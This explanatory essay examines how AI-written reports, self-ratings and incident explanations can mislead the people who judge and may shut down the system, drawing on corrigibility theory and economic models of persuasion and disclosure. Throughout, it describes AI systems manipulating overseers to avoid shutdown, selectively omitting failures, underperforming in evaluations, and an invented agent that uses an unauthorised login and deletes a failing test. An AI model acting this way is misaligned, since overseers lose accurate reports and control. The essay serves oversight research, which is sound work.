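# How AI-written self-assessments and incident explanations influence the people who judge the system

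## What separating deciders from the system stops, and which documents still reach them

An AI self-assessment is an AI system's rating of its own work, safety or abilities. An incident explanation is the system's account of why something went wrong, often including what it supposedly believed or intended at the time. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, produce many of both because the people who run them ask for a report at the end of a job and an explanation when the job goes badly. Most of these texts don't affect any important decision, but some reach people who must judge the system that wrote them and who may restrict it, retrain it or shut it down.

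The deciders are the people who judge the conduct of the system under review. In a large organisation it can be hard to tell who they are. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) asks every organisation that builds or uses frontier AI to name the person or body that can stop a training run, a deployment or an agent already at work. The power to recommend a stop or request a delay does not count. The paper compares this to a rocket launch, where a "no-go" from any station holds the rocket. A decider like this, such as a chief executive or a safety board, will seldom have watched the system work, and relies on documents.

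One proposed safeguard is a firewall, a rule that bars direct contact between the deciders and the system under review. The case for it rests on a fairly old argument about what a goal-directed system stands to gain from the people who can switch it off.

### Why a system might gain from influencing the decision

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if, among other things, it tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off and doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them. But almost any goal gives a system a reason to do the opposite. A system that chooses actions to maximize some quantity will usually get more of it by running than by standing idle, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it has no fear of death. It could disable the shutdown code or physically block the shutdown button, but it could also manipulate the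 programmers so that they never press it.

The paper turns this into a small model. The agent acts, the programmers then press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts once more. If nobody presses the button, the agent collects whatever its ordinary goal yields. If somebody does, it collects a fixed payoff *c* for shutting down. Now give the agent a choice between a default action, worth *v* if the button stays unpressed, and a manipulative action worth slightly less, *v* − χ, because deceiving people takes effort. Let *p* be the probability that the programmers leave the button alone after the default action, and δ the amount by which manipulation raises that probability. The expected gain from manipulating is

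δ(*v* − χ − *c*) − *p*χ

The first term is the extra chance of carrying on, multiplied by how much better carrying on is than shutting down. The second is the value lost to the effort. The paper's first theorem is that the whole expression is positive if *c* is low enough. With the invented values *v* = 100, χ = 5, *p* = 0.5 and δ = 0.3, manipulation benefits the agent whenever shutdown is worth less than about 87 to it, even though the manipulative action is a worse way of doing the job.

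Rewarding the agent more for shutting down does not straightforwardly solve this. If *c* is too high, the agent gains by provoking its own shutdown, perhaps by doing harm until someone presses the button. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) defends designing a system to seek shutdown. Goldstein accepts that such a system would also have a reason to manipulate people, but argues that the problem is not so serious. In the simplest case, Soares and colleagues can choose *c* so that the two incentives cancel, but they knew of no solution that met all their requirements.

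A theorem about idealised maximisers can show where an incentive comes from, but not how often a real language model acts on it. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) asked eight researchers how much access to a scheming or misaligned AI, compared with one that was not scheming, would raise the chance of a decision that weakens human control. The average estimate was roughly 20 to 30 percentage points, but the eight disagreed widely, and their answers are opinions about invented scenarios. The worry also has some support from real events. The paper opens with a July 2026 evaluation during which Anthropic's Mythos 5 used false online identities to press a software maintainer into accepting malicious code.

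### What the firewall removes and what it leaves

Early writing on AI containment treated conversation as the main danger. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, which examines systems that only answer questions, recounts role-playing experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to release him. He succeeded in three of five attempts. Five informal games with ten dollars at stake are weak evidence, but they impressed people in the field. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) concludes that nobody should hold two-way conversations with an untrusted system above some level of intelligence.

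A firewall applies that conclusion to the deciders, and it takes away four things.

Separating deciders from the system stops it from responding to their objections. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, reports on a study of 72 consultants who tried to check GPT-4's output during a problem-solving task. The harder they pushed back, the more intensely the model defended its answers. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, its replies appealed to logic, trust and emotion, and included large amounts of data and analysis that users had not requested. A reader who isn't chatting with the model can raise an objection without triggering more of these replies, which is why Walsh advises checking a model's output outside the chat.

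Separating deciders from the system makes it much harder for the system to tailor its arguments to one reader. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) describes how a system could build a psychological profile of an employee from past interactions and fit its arguments to that person's motives and biases. A system that has never interacted with the decider has no such history, although it can still write for the kind of person who sits on a safety board.

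Building rapport also takes repeated contact. The same paper imagines an AI that spends months making itself useful to safety researchers and then cites its track record when they hesitate to disable monitoring. Finally, direct pressure, such as threats, bribes or a stream of urgent messages, requires a way to contact the target.

Deciders who are separated from the system still read the text it writes. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considers limiting a system's output to "yes", "no" or "undetermined", and finds that this slows an attempt at manipulation but doesn't prevent influence through the content of the answers. For the strictest setting, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) proposes a channel too narrow to carry any message complex enough for social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people to get past security. A board judging an incident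 can hardly work through such a channel, because it needs pages of explanation, and text of that length can carry a slant. The 2017 paper also suggests that at a still higher level of intelligence, even log files and metrics would need careful handling.

According to *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an argument from isolation has to show that the system can influence the world only through a few intended channels, and that it cannot cause an unacceptable outcome through them. A firewall helps limit the number of channels but does not show that the remaining ones are harmless. Soares and colleagues would go further. They distrust any design that blocks particular channels but leaves the incentive in place, which they compare to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

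The rule also has drawbacks. It keeps deciders from questioning the system and catching it in a contradiction, and it makes them depend more on whoever prepares the documents they read.

### From event to decision

Deciders usually read material that has passed through several authors. A record is written up as an account, which is summarized and then turned into a briefing that informs the decision. An AI system may be an author at any of these stages.

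The record is the data an event leaves behind: logs, tool calls (the commands a model sends to other software) and their results, network traffic, files and timestamps. Ordinary software writes most of it. Babcock and colleagues require this, so that a programmer who inspects the system sees the computation that took place and not what the system chose to display. The record also contains text the model wrote, such as its messages, code comments and stored reasoning. For now, the record seems to survive most incidents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, collected 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. None of the agents took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from the logs, though METR says it cannot rule out worse cases that companies missed or did not disclose.

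The account is any text in which the system describes, explains or rates its own conduct. The system under review writes it, or sometimes investigators ask a fresh copy of the same model to explain what an earlier run did.

A summary condenses records and accounts for people who don't have time to read them. It may be written by a human analyst, another model, or the model under review. METR's catalogue shows how mixed the authorship can be. A language-model agent searched public documents for cases, 21 of which came from system cards, the reports Anthropic publishes about its own models. Claude Opus 4.7 then graded how severe each case was within a broader tier. Seven of the 21 concerned Opus 4.7, so the model was rating its own conduct in those cases. Nothing suggests that this biased the scores, and METR publishes its rubric, prompts and results so others can check. But someone who saw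 only the chart would be unlikely to realize that a model had graded the cases, including some of its own.

Staff or an AI assistant may write the briefing that a decider brings to a meeting. Levy and colleagues invent a company whose chief executive gets her daily briefing from Oracle, the firm's internal AI. Over a year, Oracle supplies analyses in which safety work appears to weaken the firm's market position, without mentioning that a longer period would have shown otherwise. Then it presents a guess about a competitor as near-certain and leaves out the innocent explanations. She pushes to cut the safety testing short. Barring her from chatting with Oracle would change little in this story if an aide still brought her the same briefing.

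*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* is a real example of the step with people in charge of it. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put their names to the judgment that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. An internal team and METR each reviewed the report over several rounds of revision. Both could see evidence beyond what the report presented, and both endorsed the level of risk while doubting some of the argument and evidence. The reviewers' access to that further evidence matters more than the names on the report, because a reviewer who sees only the report can check only whether it is internally consistent.

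A person or a panel makes the decision, though a model may well have drafted the reasons they sign. Each document leading up to the decision is shorter than the one before it. If the account leaves out an awkward fact, the summary and the briefing will too, unless someone along the way checks the record.

Six kinds of document can carry the system's own words, or its choice of facts, to the decider:

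- The final work report is the message with which an agent closes a job, stating what it did and how it turned out.
- The chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers; it sits with the actions and tool results in the transcript, the stored sequence of a run.
- The incident explanation gives causes for something that went wrong, including what the system supposedly believed or intended.
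- The self-rating is a score or verdict on the system's own work, safety or abilities.
- The summary of evidence boils down logs, transcripts or test results, possibly those of the system that writes it.
- Comments on a draft assessment are the corrections and objections a system supplies when evaluators show it what they plan to conclude.

The chain of thought is both a record and an account. It is good evidence that the model produced those words at that moment, but much weaker evidence that the words give the real cause of what followed. Letting the system comment on its judges' draft deserves more suspicion than it may seem to, because the system can then read their reasoning and reply to it, which restores much of the dialogue the firewall was meant to end.

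### Three ways an account can mislead

Levy and colleagues separate behaviour that changes the data people can observe from communication that changes how people interpret the data. An agent that tampers with a test result changes the data. Accounts mostly affect how people interpret it, and they can go wrong there in three ways.

Suppose an agent has to install software by a deadline. It switches off a security check to finish on time, and two of the twelve tests fail. Reporting "All twelve tests passed" would be false. "The software is installed and ten tests passed" would be true but would leave out the failures and the security check. A complete account could say "Ten of twelve tests pass, and finishing on time meant switching off one security check" or "The agent switched off a security check to finish on time, and two of twelve tests fail." Both versions give the same facts, but a reader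 could easily form a different view of the agent from each.

Dassanayake and colleagues call it explicit deception when a system creates a false belief by making false claims, and implicit deception when it does so by selectively omitting contrary evidence. Such omission is one form of selective emphasis, which is the choice of which true facts to report or put first. Framing is wording the same facts so that they suggest a different judgment.

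False statements, omissions and misleading framing need different checks. A single log line can expose a false statement. To notice an omission, a reader must already know what else happened or have the record to hand. In preliminary tests by Levy and colleagues, with language models in all the roles, automated judges were generally good at spotting slanted advice on questions with a correct answer, but failed when they could not see the source documents. Readers can miss misleading framing even when they compare an account with the record line by line, because every line is accurate. A second account of the same facts exposes the framing, but someone has to write that account.

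### Why none of this requires intent

All three faults can arise without the system planning to slant its reports in order to survive, though it may do that too, as the argument from shutdown incentives suggests. Levy and colleagues define persuasion to include non-strategic cases, such as hallucinations (false statements that a model produces with no basis), because these also lead to worse decisions and are hard to tell from deliberate ones.

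Ordinary training can also produce faulty reports. A model writes many reports, a person or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of text more likely. If the scorer cannot check the record and tends to prefer news of success, an unnoticed false claim of success scores higher than an honest admission of failure. A report that omits a failed test likewise scores higher than one that includes it, and a gentle phrase scores higher than a blunt one. After enough rounds, the model writes all three kinds of faulty report more often, without needing any notion of a board or a shutdown. Dassanayake and colleagues cite an experiment by Williams and others (2025) in which models optimised for user feedback learned to manipulate vulnerable users into giving good ratings while behaving properly with everyone else. They classify the result as strategic manipulation, but whether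 or not that term is right, the pressure to manipulate came from the ratings.

Scorers who check the record and penalize omissions discourage slanted reports. The mechanism therefore makes such reports possible but not inevitable, and how common they are has to be measured.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replaces the shutdown button in older models with a more general shutdown request, and requires that an agent not try to prevent such requests in the relevant circumstances. A board's order to suspend a system would be such a request. A model trained into a habit of writing flattering reports could meet this requirement, since it isn't trying to prevent anything, but the board might still never issue the order because of those reports.

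Levy and colleagues expect strategic persuasion, where it exists, to have larger consequences for safety than a habit learned in training. A habit should turn up in routine reports with nothing at stake, where auditors can look for it. A system that slants its reports on purpose might do so only when the decision concerns the system itself. A clean history of routine reports would then be poor evidence about its reports on those decisions.

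## How a truthful report can sway a careful judge

An account can help the system that wrote it even if every sentence is true and the reader knows what the system stands to gain. Economists have worked out how far this influence can go, using models in which a sender has information and a receiver makes a decision that matters to both. The sender's influence depends on whether it picks a test before anyone sees the result, picks which facts to report from those the receiver can check, or makes claims the receiver cannot check.

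The receivers in these models are ideal readers. Each starts with a probability (the prior) and revises it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for taking in new evidence, to get a new probability (the posterior). Wording makes no difference to such a reader. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, remarks that without extra assumptions the form of a signal doesn't affect the information it can carry. The models therefore cover selective emphasis but not framing, which can only sway readers who are not ideal.

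### Choosing the test

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) begins with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The law requires him to report the full result of his investigation, but he decides how to investigate, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert. The judge starts with a 30% probability of guilt and convicts if the evidence raises it to 50% or more. If the investigation always uncovered the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. With the investigation that suits the prosecutor best, the judge convicts 60%, despite knowing that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions.

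In an AI version of this example, a panel replaces the judge and an AI system replaces the prosecutor. The panel initially believes there is a 0.3 probability that the system is safe, and it will let the system run only if that probability is at least 0.5. The system reports "fit" whenever it is safe and in 3 out of 7 cases when it is not, and otherwise reports "unfit". The panel knows this policy.

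Of 100 such systems, 30 are safe, and all 30 report "fit". Of the 70 unsafe ones, 30 report "fit" and 40 report "unfit". Half of the 60 systems that report "fit" are therefore safe, so when a panel reads "fit", the probability that the system is safe is exactly 0.5. That meets the bar, so 60 of the 100 systems keep running.

"Fit" could mean "passed the acceptance test", where every safe system passes and so do three in seven unsafe ones. Each report would then be accurate, but the choice of test would slant it. An agent that writes its own checks before rating its own work can make that choice.

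The general limit follows from counting. Write *p* for the prior, *t* for the panel's threshold and *q* for the share of cases in which the system runs. The panel lets it run only when the posterior is at least *t*, so the cases in which it is both safe and running make up at least *q* × *t* of the total. They can't make up more than *p*, because that is the share of safe cases altogether. So *qt* ≤ *p*, or

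*q* ≤ *p* / *t*

With *p* = 0.3 and *t* = 0.5, this gives 60%. The system reaches the limit by reporting "fit" in every safe case and in unsafe cases with probability *p*(1 − *t*) / (*t*(1 − *p*)), which gives the 3 in 7. If the panel raises its threshold to 0.9, an unsafe system can report "fit" at most 1 time in 21, and the share that runs falls to 0.3 / 0.9, or 33%. Out of 100 systems, the panel then leaves about three unsafe ones running, down from 30.

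In this model, the stricter threshold shuts down no safe systems, because the system's best policy still passes all of them. Real tests make mistakes in both directions, so a real panel that raised its threshold would shut down some safe systems too. The model also assumes that the system can revise its policy to suit the new threshold. A system with a fixed policy of 3 in 7 would stop running.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating gives the sender a larger gain, as long as the receiver reasons correctly. A system that could argue with the panel for a week would still face the limit of *p* / *t*, which it can already reach with a one-word report. A firewall that blocks conversation but lets the report through therefore doesn't lower the limit for an ideal reader. It can protect other readers, whom conversation would sway beyond that limit.

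The reports don't make the panel's decisions more accurate overall. At a threshold of 0.5, it decides correctly in 70 cases out of 100, leaving 30 safe systems running and stopping 40 unsafe ones. It would have been right just as often if it had ignored the reports and shut every system down. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies this shortfall for an AI that reports on many yes-or-no facts at once. The human tries to guess each fact correctly, while the AI's objective is to get as many guesses of "yes" as possible. If the facts are independent, the human gains nothing over guessing from the prior. If they are correlated, the AI's best policy can improve the human's results, but by no more than half. The largest gain shown in the paper is about 26%, in an example with six facts.

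Under the best policy, a panel that shuts a system down can be certain it was unsafe, because safe systems never report "unfit". When the panel lets a system run, its posterior probability that the system is safe is exactly at the threshold of 0.5, so a little independent evidence can tip the decision. Suppose an outside check passes 90% of safe systems and 80% of unsafe ones. Even though this check is weak, if a system that reported "fit" fails it, the probability that the system is safe drops from 0.5 to about 0.33.

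The system's policy therefore depends on accurate information about the panel's threshold. If the policy is designed for 0.5 and the panel requires 0.6, "fit" never convinces the panel. Robertson reworks the courtroom example with a loss-averse judge, who minds convicting an innocent person more than he values a correct verdict. This judge convicts only when the probability of guilt is above two thirds, which keeps the conviction rate below 45%. Robertson also shows that the analysis depends on the prosecutor knowing precisely how loss-averse the judge is. A firewall that keeps the panel's threshold private could therefore help for a reason that has little to do with conversation, although organisations often have good reasons to publish their thresholds.

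The analysis so far assumes a panel that would shut the system down if it heard nothing. Systems already in use often face a panel that would keep them running by default. If the panel's prior is 0.8 and its threshold is 0.5, it will always let the system run unless it learns something new, so the system's best report is an empty one. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes the usual outcome of these models as "carefully designed partial transparency", but a trusted system can do best with no transparency.

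### Choosing from the record

Much of what a panel sees is selected from a longer record. Suppose a record holds ten independent items, such as task outcomes. Each is favourable with probability 0.8 if the system is safe and 0.4 if it is not, and the prior probability that it is safe is 0.5. The report has room for three items, and the system includes three favourable ones.

A reader who ignores the selection treats them as three ordinary observations. Each is twice as likely if the system is safe (0.8 / 0.4), so together they multiply the odds of safety by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Even odds become 8 to 1, a probability of 8/9, or 89%, that the system is safe.

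The careful reader asks how often a system would be able to show three favourable items out of ten. A safe system almost always can: the probability is above 0.9999. An unsafe system can't do it if its record holds none, one or two, and the chances of that are

- none: 0.6¹⁰ = 0.006
- one: 10 × 0.4 × 0.6⁹ = 0.040
- two: 45 × 0.4² × 0.6⁸ = 0.121

These add up to 0.167, so an unsafe system can produce the same report with probability 0.833. The report therefore multiplies the odds that the system is safe by only 1 / 0.833 = 1.2. Three true and favourable facts raise the reader's probability that it is safe from 50% to 1.2 / 2.2, or about 55%. Whether people actually make this correction has to be tested in experiments.

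To make the correction, the reader has to know why the report contains three items, because the same three favourable facts can support very different conclusions depending on the reason.

| How the three favourable items came to be in the report | Probability that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| The panel drew three items at random from the record | 89% |
| The system chose them from a record that held either three items or ten, with equal chance | 63% |
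| The system chose them from ten, with room for only three | 55% |
| The system chose them from ten and could have shown as many as it liked | 0.4% |

The drop in the last row comes from the seven missing items. If the system had room to report more good news and would have done so, the items it left out must be unfavourable. A record with three favourable and seven unfavourable items is 273 times more likely to come from an unsafe system than from a safe one.

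Milgrom proves a general version of the case with limited room. A salesman has *N* pieces of data about a product, and the buyer can take in only *k* of them. In equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone, the salesman shows the *k* most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst piece shown. More room helps the buyer, even though the salesman still chooses what to show. With room for seven of the ten items, a report of seven favourable ones would put the probability of safety at about 94%.

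The calculation also assumes that the items are independent, but the items in an agent's work log seldom are. Ten passing tests of the same function may amount to one piece of evidence, so an agent that reports all ten can mislead a reader who counts them separately.

### When silence counts against the reporter

That last row illustrates a result that Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom both published in 1981. If a sender can withhold facts but can't misstate them, a sceptical receiver can make the sender disclose everything.

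Suppose that every system under review has a test grade from 1 to 10, all equally likely. Each system can show its grade or withhold it, and the panel can verify any grade it sees. If every system withheld its grade, the panel would assume the average, 5.5, so systems with a 6 or more would do better by showing theirs. Once they do, a withheld grade must be between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so systems with a 4 or 5 show theirs too. The remaining grades average 2, so systems with a 3 show theirs, followed by those with a 2. Economists call this process unravelling, and it ends when only systems with a 1 withhold their grades, which the panel can infer.

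Vague statements unravel in the same way. In Milgrom's example, a seller claims that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, and the buyer may conclude that it doesn't exceed the standard by much. A panel that reads "at least 90% of tests passed" should likewise assume the figure is 90%.

The argument works only if the panel can check the facts and also knows that the missing fact exists. Milgrom says explicitly that his buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and calls this an extreme form of the assumption. He suggests making the number of facts random and impossible to verify, but doesn't pursue the idea.

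Company managers often hold back forecasts that would move the share price, even when releasing them would not harm the firm's earnings. Dye (1985) argues in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* that they do so because investors can't tell whether a silent manager has any news.

Suppose the grading example now has twenty systems, one at each grade from 1 to 10 and ten that never took the test and can't prove it. The untested systems are average, so the panel would rate them 5.5 if it could identify them. If the systems with grades of 1 to 4 keep quiet, the panel can't tell the fourteen silent systems apart and gives each the group's average, (10 × 5.5 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 14, or about 4.6. A system with a 4 does better by staying silent and one with a 5 does better by showing its grade, so the process stops there. The panel rates even the system with the worst possible grade as nearly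 average, and it rates the untested systems too low. Even if only one system in ten had missed the test, grades 1 and 2 would stay hidden.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes the same thing for a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. He announces high quality when he finds it and says nothing when he finds low quality, so buyers can't tell a bad result from an inconclusive one. An AI agent can easily end up without a result because a test crashed, a tool returned nothing, or the agent never ran the check. A panel that sees only the final report can't tell these cases from a failure that the agent left out. A list of the checks that ran, or a fixed set of questions that every report must answer, would remove much of the ambiguity.

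Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, points out that investors can sometimes tell when managers have withheld information. If bad news arrives from elsewhere and managers respond by revealing that things are less bad than people feared, they must have had that information all along. Investigators could apply this to a system that offers reassuring details only after someone else has found the incident, though they'd need to rule out that it looked the details up afterwards.

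Unravelling works because a sender with middling news discloses it after seeing that silence will count against them. A language model may leave out a fact because its training favoured short reports, or because the fact appeared early in a very long run. If nothing in its training or instructions makes it respond to the panel's scepticism, it will keep leaving out harmless facts and the panel will keep penalising it for doing so. An omission is then still a reason to check the record, but weak evidence of what the record contains.

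There is not always one correct way to interpret silence. According to *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026), models in which senders can prove only part of what they know, or have only coarse evidence, tend to have many equilibria, depending on how the receiver would interpret a message that nobody sends. A panel that announces beforehand how it will treat a missing item therefore helps settle what the omission means.

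### Claims nobody can check

Some statements in an incident explanation, such as "The agent believed it had permission", can't be checked. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed messages that cost nothing to send and that the receiver can't verify, which economists call cheap talk. They found that the sender, in effect, reports only which of several ranges the truth falls into.

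For example, a system's reliability might be any number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Only the system knows this number. The panel wants to grant a level of autonomy equal to the reliability, but the system does best with 0.12 more than that. If the panel believed exact figures, the system would gain by overstating its reliability by 0.12. The panel would learn to subtract 0.12, the system would then gain by adding more, and exact figures would soon be worthless.

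The panel can still rely on a less precise message. Suppose the system can say only "low", for anything below 0.26, or "high", for anything above. The panel responds with the midpoint of the reported range, 0.13 or 0.63. For a system at exactly 0.26, the best response would be 0.38, which is equally far from both, so either word serves it equally well. Below 0.26, "low" brings the panel's response closer to the system's best outcome, and above 0.26, "high" does, so the system gains nothing by misreporting.

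Each range has to be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.48. Two ranges fit between 0 and 1 and three do not. As the bias shrinks more ranges fit, and at a bias of 0.25 or above the system can't convey anything. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem and repaired the proof.)

The panel that must choose between running and shutting down is even worse off. The system's goal is to keep running whether or not it is safe, so it always sends the word that keeps it running. A panel that understands this learns nothing from the word and shuts down all 100 systems, including the 30 safe ones, while a panel that believes the word leaves all 100 running.

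Real senders may fall between lying freely and always telling the truth. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models senders who can lie but are penalised for it. Training that penalises false statements could have a similar effect on a language model. If the training doesn't also penalise omissions, the model will behave more like Milgrom's salesman, who can withhold facts but can't misstate them.

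In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models in almost exactly this game. They gave each model a number between 0 and 1, a bias and the payoff rule, and asked it for a message to a receiver. The models mostly stated the number plus the bias rather than giving a range. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. On a scale where 1 means the message conveys the number fully, the models' pooled score was about 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, while the theory predicts 0.18. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference.

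A reader who knows the bias can therefore recover the truth by subtracting a constant, while a reader who doesn't know it will be wrong by the full amount. The models could also play the strategic game when prompted. When told how many ranges the theory predicts, the reasoning models named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages. But a bare number with the bias written into the prompt is very different from an incident explanation, where nobody has told the reader how biased the author is or in which direction.

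### How well AI systems fit the models

The models give different results for the same panel because they rest on different assumptions about what binds the sender. Whether the 60% limit applies to a real AI system depends on whether the system is committed to a reporting policy and whether the panel knows that policy. In a review, Kamenica (2019) describes the receivers in this theory as decision makers who understand how the information is generated.

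A trained model partly meets the commitment requirement. Its weights, the numbers that fix how it responds, stay the same between updates, so in any given situation it produces each possible report with a stable probability, and in that sense it has a policy. But in the theory, the purpose of commitment is to stop the sender from changing or hiding a result after seeing it. Fixed weights don't prevent that, because a model can consistently describe failures more vaguely than successes.

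Hasani Balyani and colleagues argue for this reason that cheap talk is the right model for language-model advisers, which write after seeing the relevant facts and can't bind themselves to a policy that outsiders can verify. Yachbes and Tardos assume the opposite, that the AI commits and the human knows the scheme. Each assumption suits a different document. A final work report in free prose is close to cheap talk wherever the panel can't check it. A test specified in advance and run by an outside laboratory is close to Bayesian persuasion. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of drug trials, where companies must submit the design to the regulator before the trial begins.

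*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) tries to get around the problem in ordinary dialogue. Its persuader makes no commitment beforehand and explains its reporting scheme during the conversation. This may work as a persuasion technique, but it does little for a panel, because "failures always appear in these reports" is one more claim that the panel can't check from the text.

The limit of *p* / *t* holds only if the panel knows the policy well enough to correct for it by the right amount. In the original example, an unsafe system reports "fit" 3 times in 7. If the panel thinks the rate is 1 in 7, it takes "fit" to mean a 75% chance of safety and lets the system run. It would do the same if the true rate were 7 in 7, and all 100 systems would pass. If the panel thinks the rate is 5 in 7, it takes "fit" to mean a 37.5% chance of safety and shuts down every system, including the safe ones,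 so a mistake about the policy can hurt the system as well as the panel.

The obvious remedy is to measure the policy by giving the model many cases in which the evaluators already know the truth and counting how often it wrongly reports "fit". The count has to use a record of what the model did. Shin (2026) argues in *The Compliance Gap* that training which rewards a model's text without observing its conduct will inevitably make the two diverge, and that no reader can detect the gap from the text alone. In his experiments, models agreed to open files one at a time and then processed them in a batch. Nine people who read only the text identified none of the 15 sessions in which the model had followed the instruction.

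Shin's claim that the gap is undetectable goes further than his theorem supports. The theorem shows that no analysis of a text can extract more information about conduct than the text contains, but it leaves open how much that is, and automated auditors in the same study did recover 40%. The variation in the models' behavior across tasks may be more useful to a panel. They followed the prescribed procedure 97% of the time when keeping an audit trail, but between 0 and 4% of the time when reading files or masking private data. An error rate measured on one kind of task may therefore be a very poor guide to the rate on another.

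The error rate may also change once people use the reports to make decisions. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) models an agent that chooses how well to perform in an evaluation when a strong result would count against its later deployment. If nobody uses the result, the agent performs as well as it can. The more heavily the evaluators rely on the result and the more the agent gains from deployment, the more it underperforms. If a language model behaved this way, an error rate measured in trials whose results nobody used would be too low.

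## How people read framed and one-sided accounts

In economic theory, an ideal reader discounts a report for whatever its author may have left out and is not swayed by its wording. Psychologists and economists have tested for decades whether real people do the same. Their subjects judged epidemics, lawsuits and numbers on a screen, not AI systems, so this section begins with an example of what someone judging an AI system might have to read.

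### One run, three true accounts

A company asks an AI agent to repair its billing software, which prints the wrong date on some invoices. The run's log lists 40 actions.

| Actions | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 1–12 | Read the code and reproduced the fault |
| 13 | Tried to open the customer database with its own login, which the database refused |
| 14–16 | Searched the configuration files and found the deployment team's login |
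| 17–22 | Read customer records with that login and found the cause of the fault |
| 23–30 | Rewrote the date conversion, which cured the fault |
| 31 | Ran the 25 tests, one of which failed |
| 32–34 | Made two attempts to get the failing test to pass |
| 35 | Deleted the failing test |
| 36 | Ran the remaining 24 tests, which all passed |
| 37–40 | Saved the changes, closed the ticket and wrote a final report |

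Nobody had given the agent the deployment team's login. The deleted test checked that refunds keep their original date, so the software may now get refunds wrong. Here is one account of the run:

> Invoices now show the right date. The fault lay in the date conversion, which the agent rewrote. All 24 tests pass.

Every sentence is true, but the account leaves out the login and the deletion. The phrase "all 24 tests" is accurate only because the agent deleted the 25th. This is selective emphasis, and a manager who read the account would probably close the matter and leave the agent running.

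A second account puts the missing facts back:

> Invoices now show the right date. When the database refused the agent's login, the agent kept the work moving with the deployment team's login, which it found in a configuration file. It retired one test that still failed after two attempts to fix it, and the other 24 pass.

Now the reader knows about both problems, but "kept the work moving" and "retired" make them sound routine. The manager might decide the agent is resourceful and needs clearer permissions.

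The third account has the same facts as the second:

> The agent took the deployment team's login from a configuration file and used it to access a database that had rejected the agent's own login. It deleted a test that still failed after two attempted fixes. The other 24 tests pass, and invoices now show the right date.

This version puts the bad news first and uses blunter verbs. The same manager might suspend the agent until someone has looked into it.

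### The same facts in different words

Tversky and Kahneman (1981) presented the best-known evidence that wording alone can change a decision in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They gave short questionnaires to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia. One question described a disease that would kill 600 people and offered two programs against it. Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both programs would save 200 people on average. Of the 152 students who answered this version, 72% chose program A, the certain option.

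Tversky and Kahneman also described the choice in terms of how many people would die, and the preference reversed. Saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, so only the wording had changed. They found similar reversals in choices about money, including some for real money.

Each group of students saw only one version. A panel that receives a single account of an incident is in the same position, with nothing to indicate that the incident could have been described differently. "The repaired software passed 24 of its 25 original tests" and "The repaired software failed one of its 25 original tests" describe the same result, just as 200 saved and 400 dead did for the students.

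The experiment is only loosely comparable to the invented run, though. The students were choosing between a sure thing and a gamble, and the wording changed how they felt about the risk. A panel that reads "retired" instead of "deleted" is judging conduct, and the two words differ slightly in meaning, since "retired" suggests that the test was no longer useful. The disease problem shows that people can reverse a choice when the facts stay the same, but it doesn't measure how much the softer verb would help the agent.

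### Knowing that the other side is missing

A panel usually knows that an account comes from the system under review, but knowing this may not be enough for the panel to correct for any one-sidedness in it.

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave 137 students six short legal disputes. Some students acted as jurors, who read the background of each case and both sides' arguments and then voted. The others read the background alone or with one side's arguments, and estimated how many out of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff. The instructions stated repeatedly that the jurors had seen more information than they had.

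The researchers made the missing side easy to imagine. In one case, a drugstore manager had a union representative arrested for talking to employees on the shop floor. The background explained that the union's contract let the store forbid this, but that the store had never enforced the rule before. The store's lawyers relied on the contract, while the representative's lawyers argued that the store had allowed such conversations for years. Neither side added new facts, so a student who had read only one side's arguments could have worked out most of the other's.

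The students who read only one side's arguments didn't adjust enough for what they hadn't read. Those who had read the plaintiff's arguments predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average, and those who had read the defendant's predicted 9.5. Students who had read both sides predicted 11.3.

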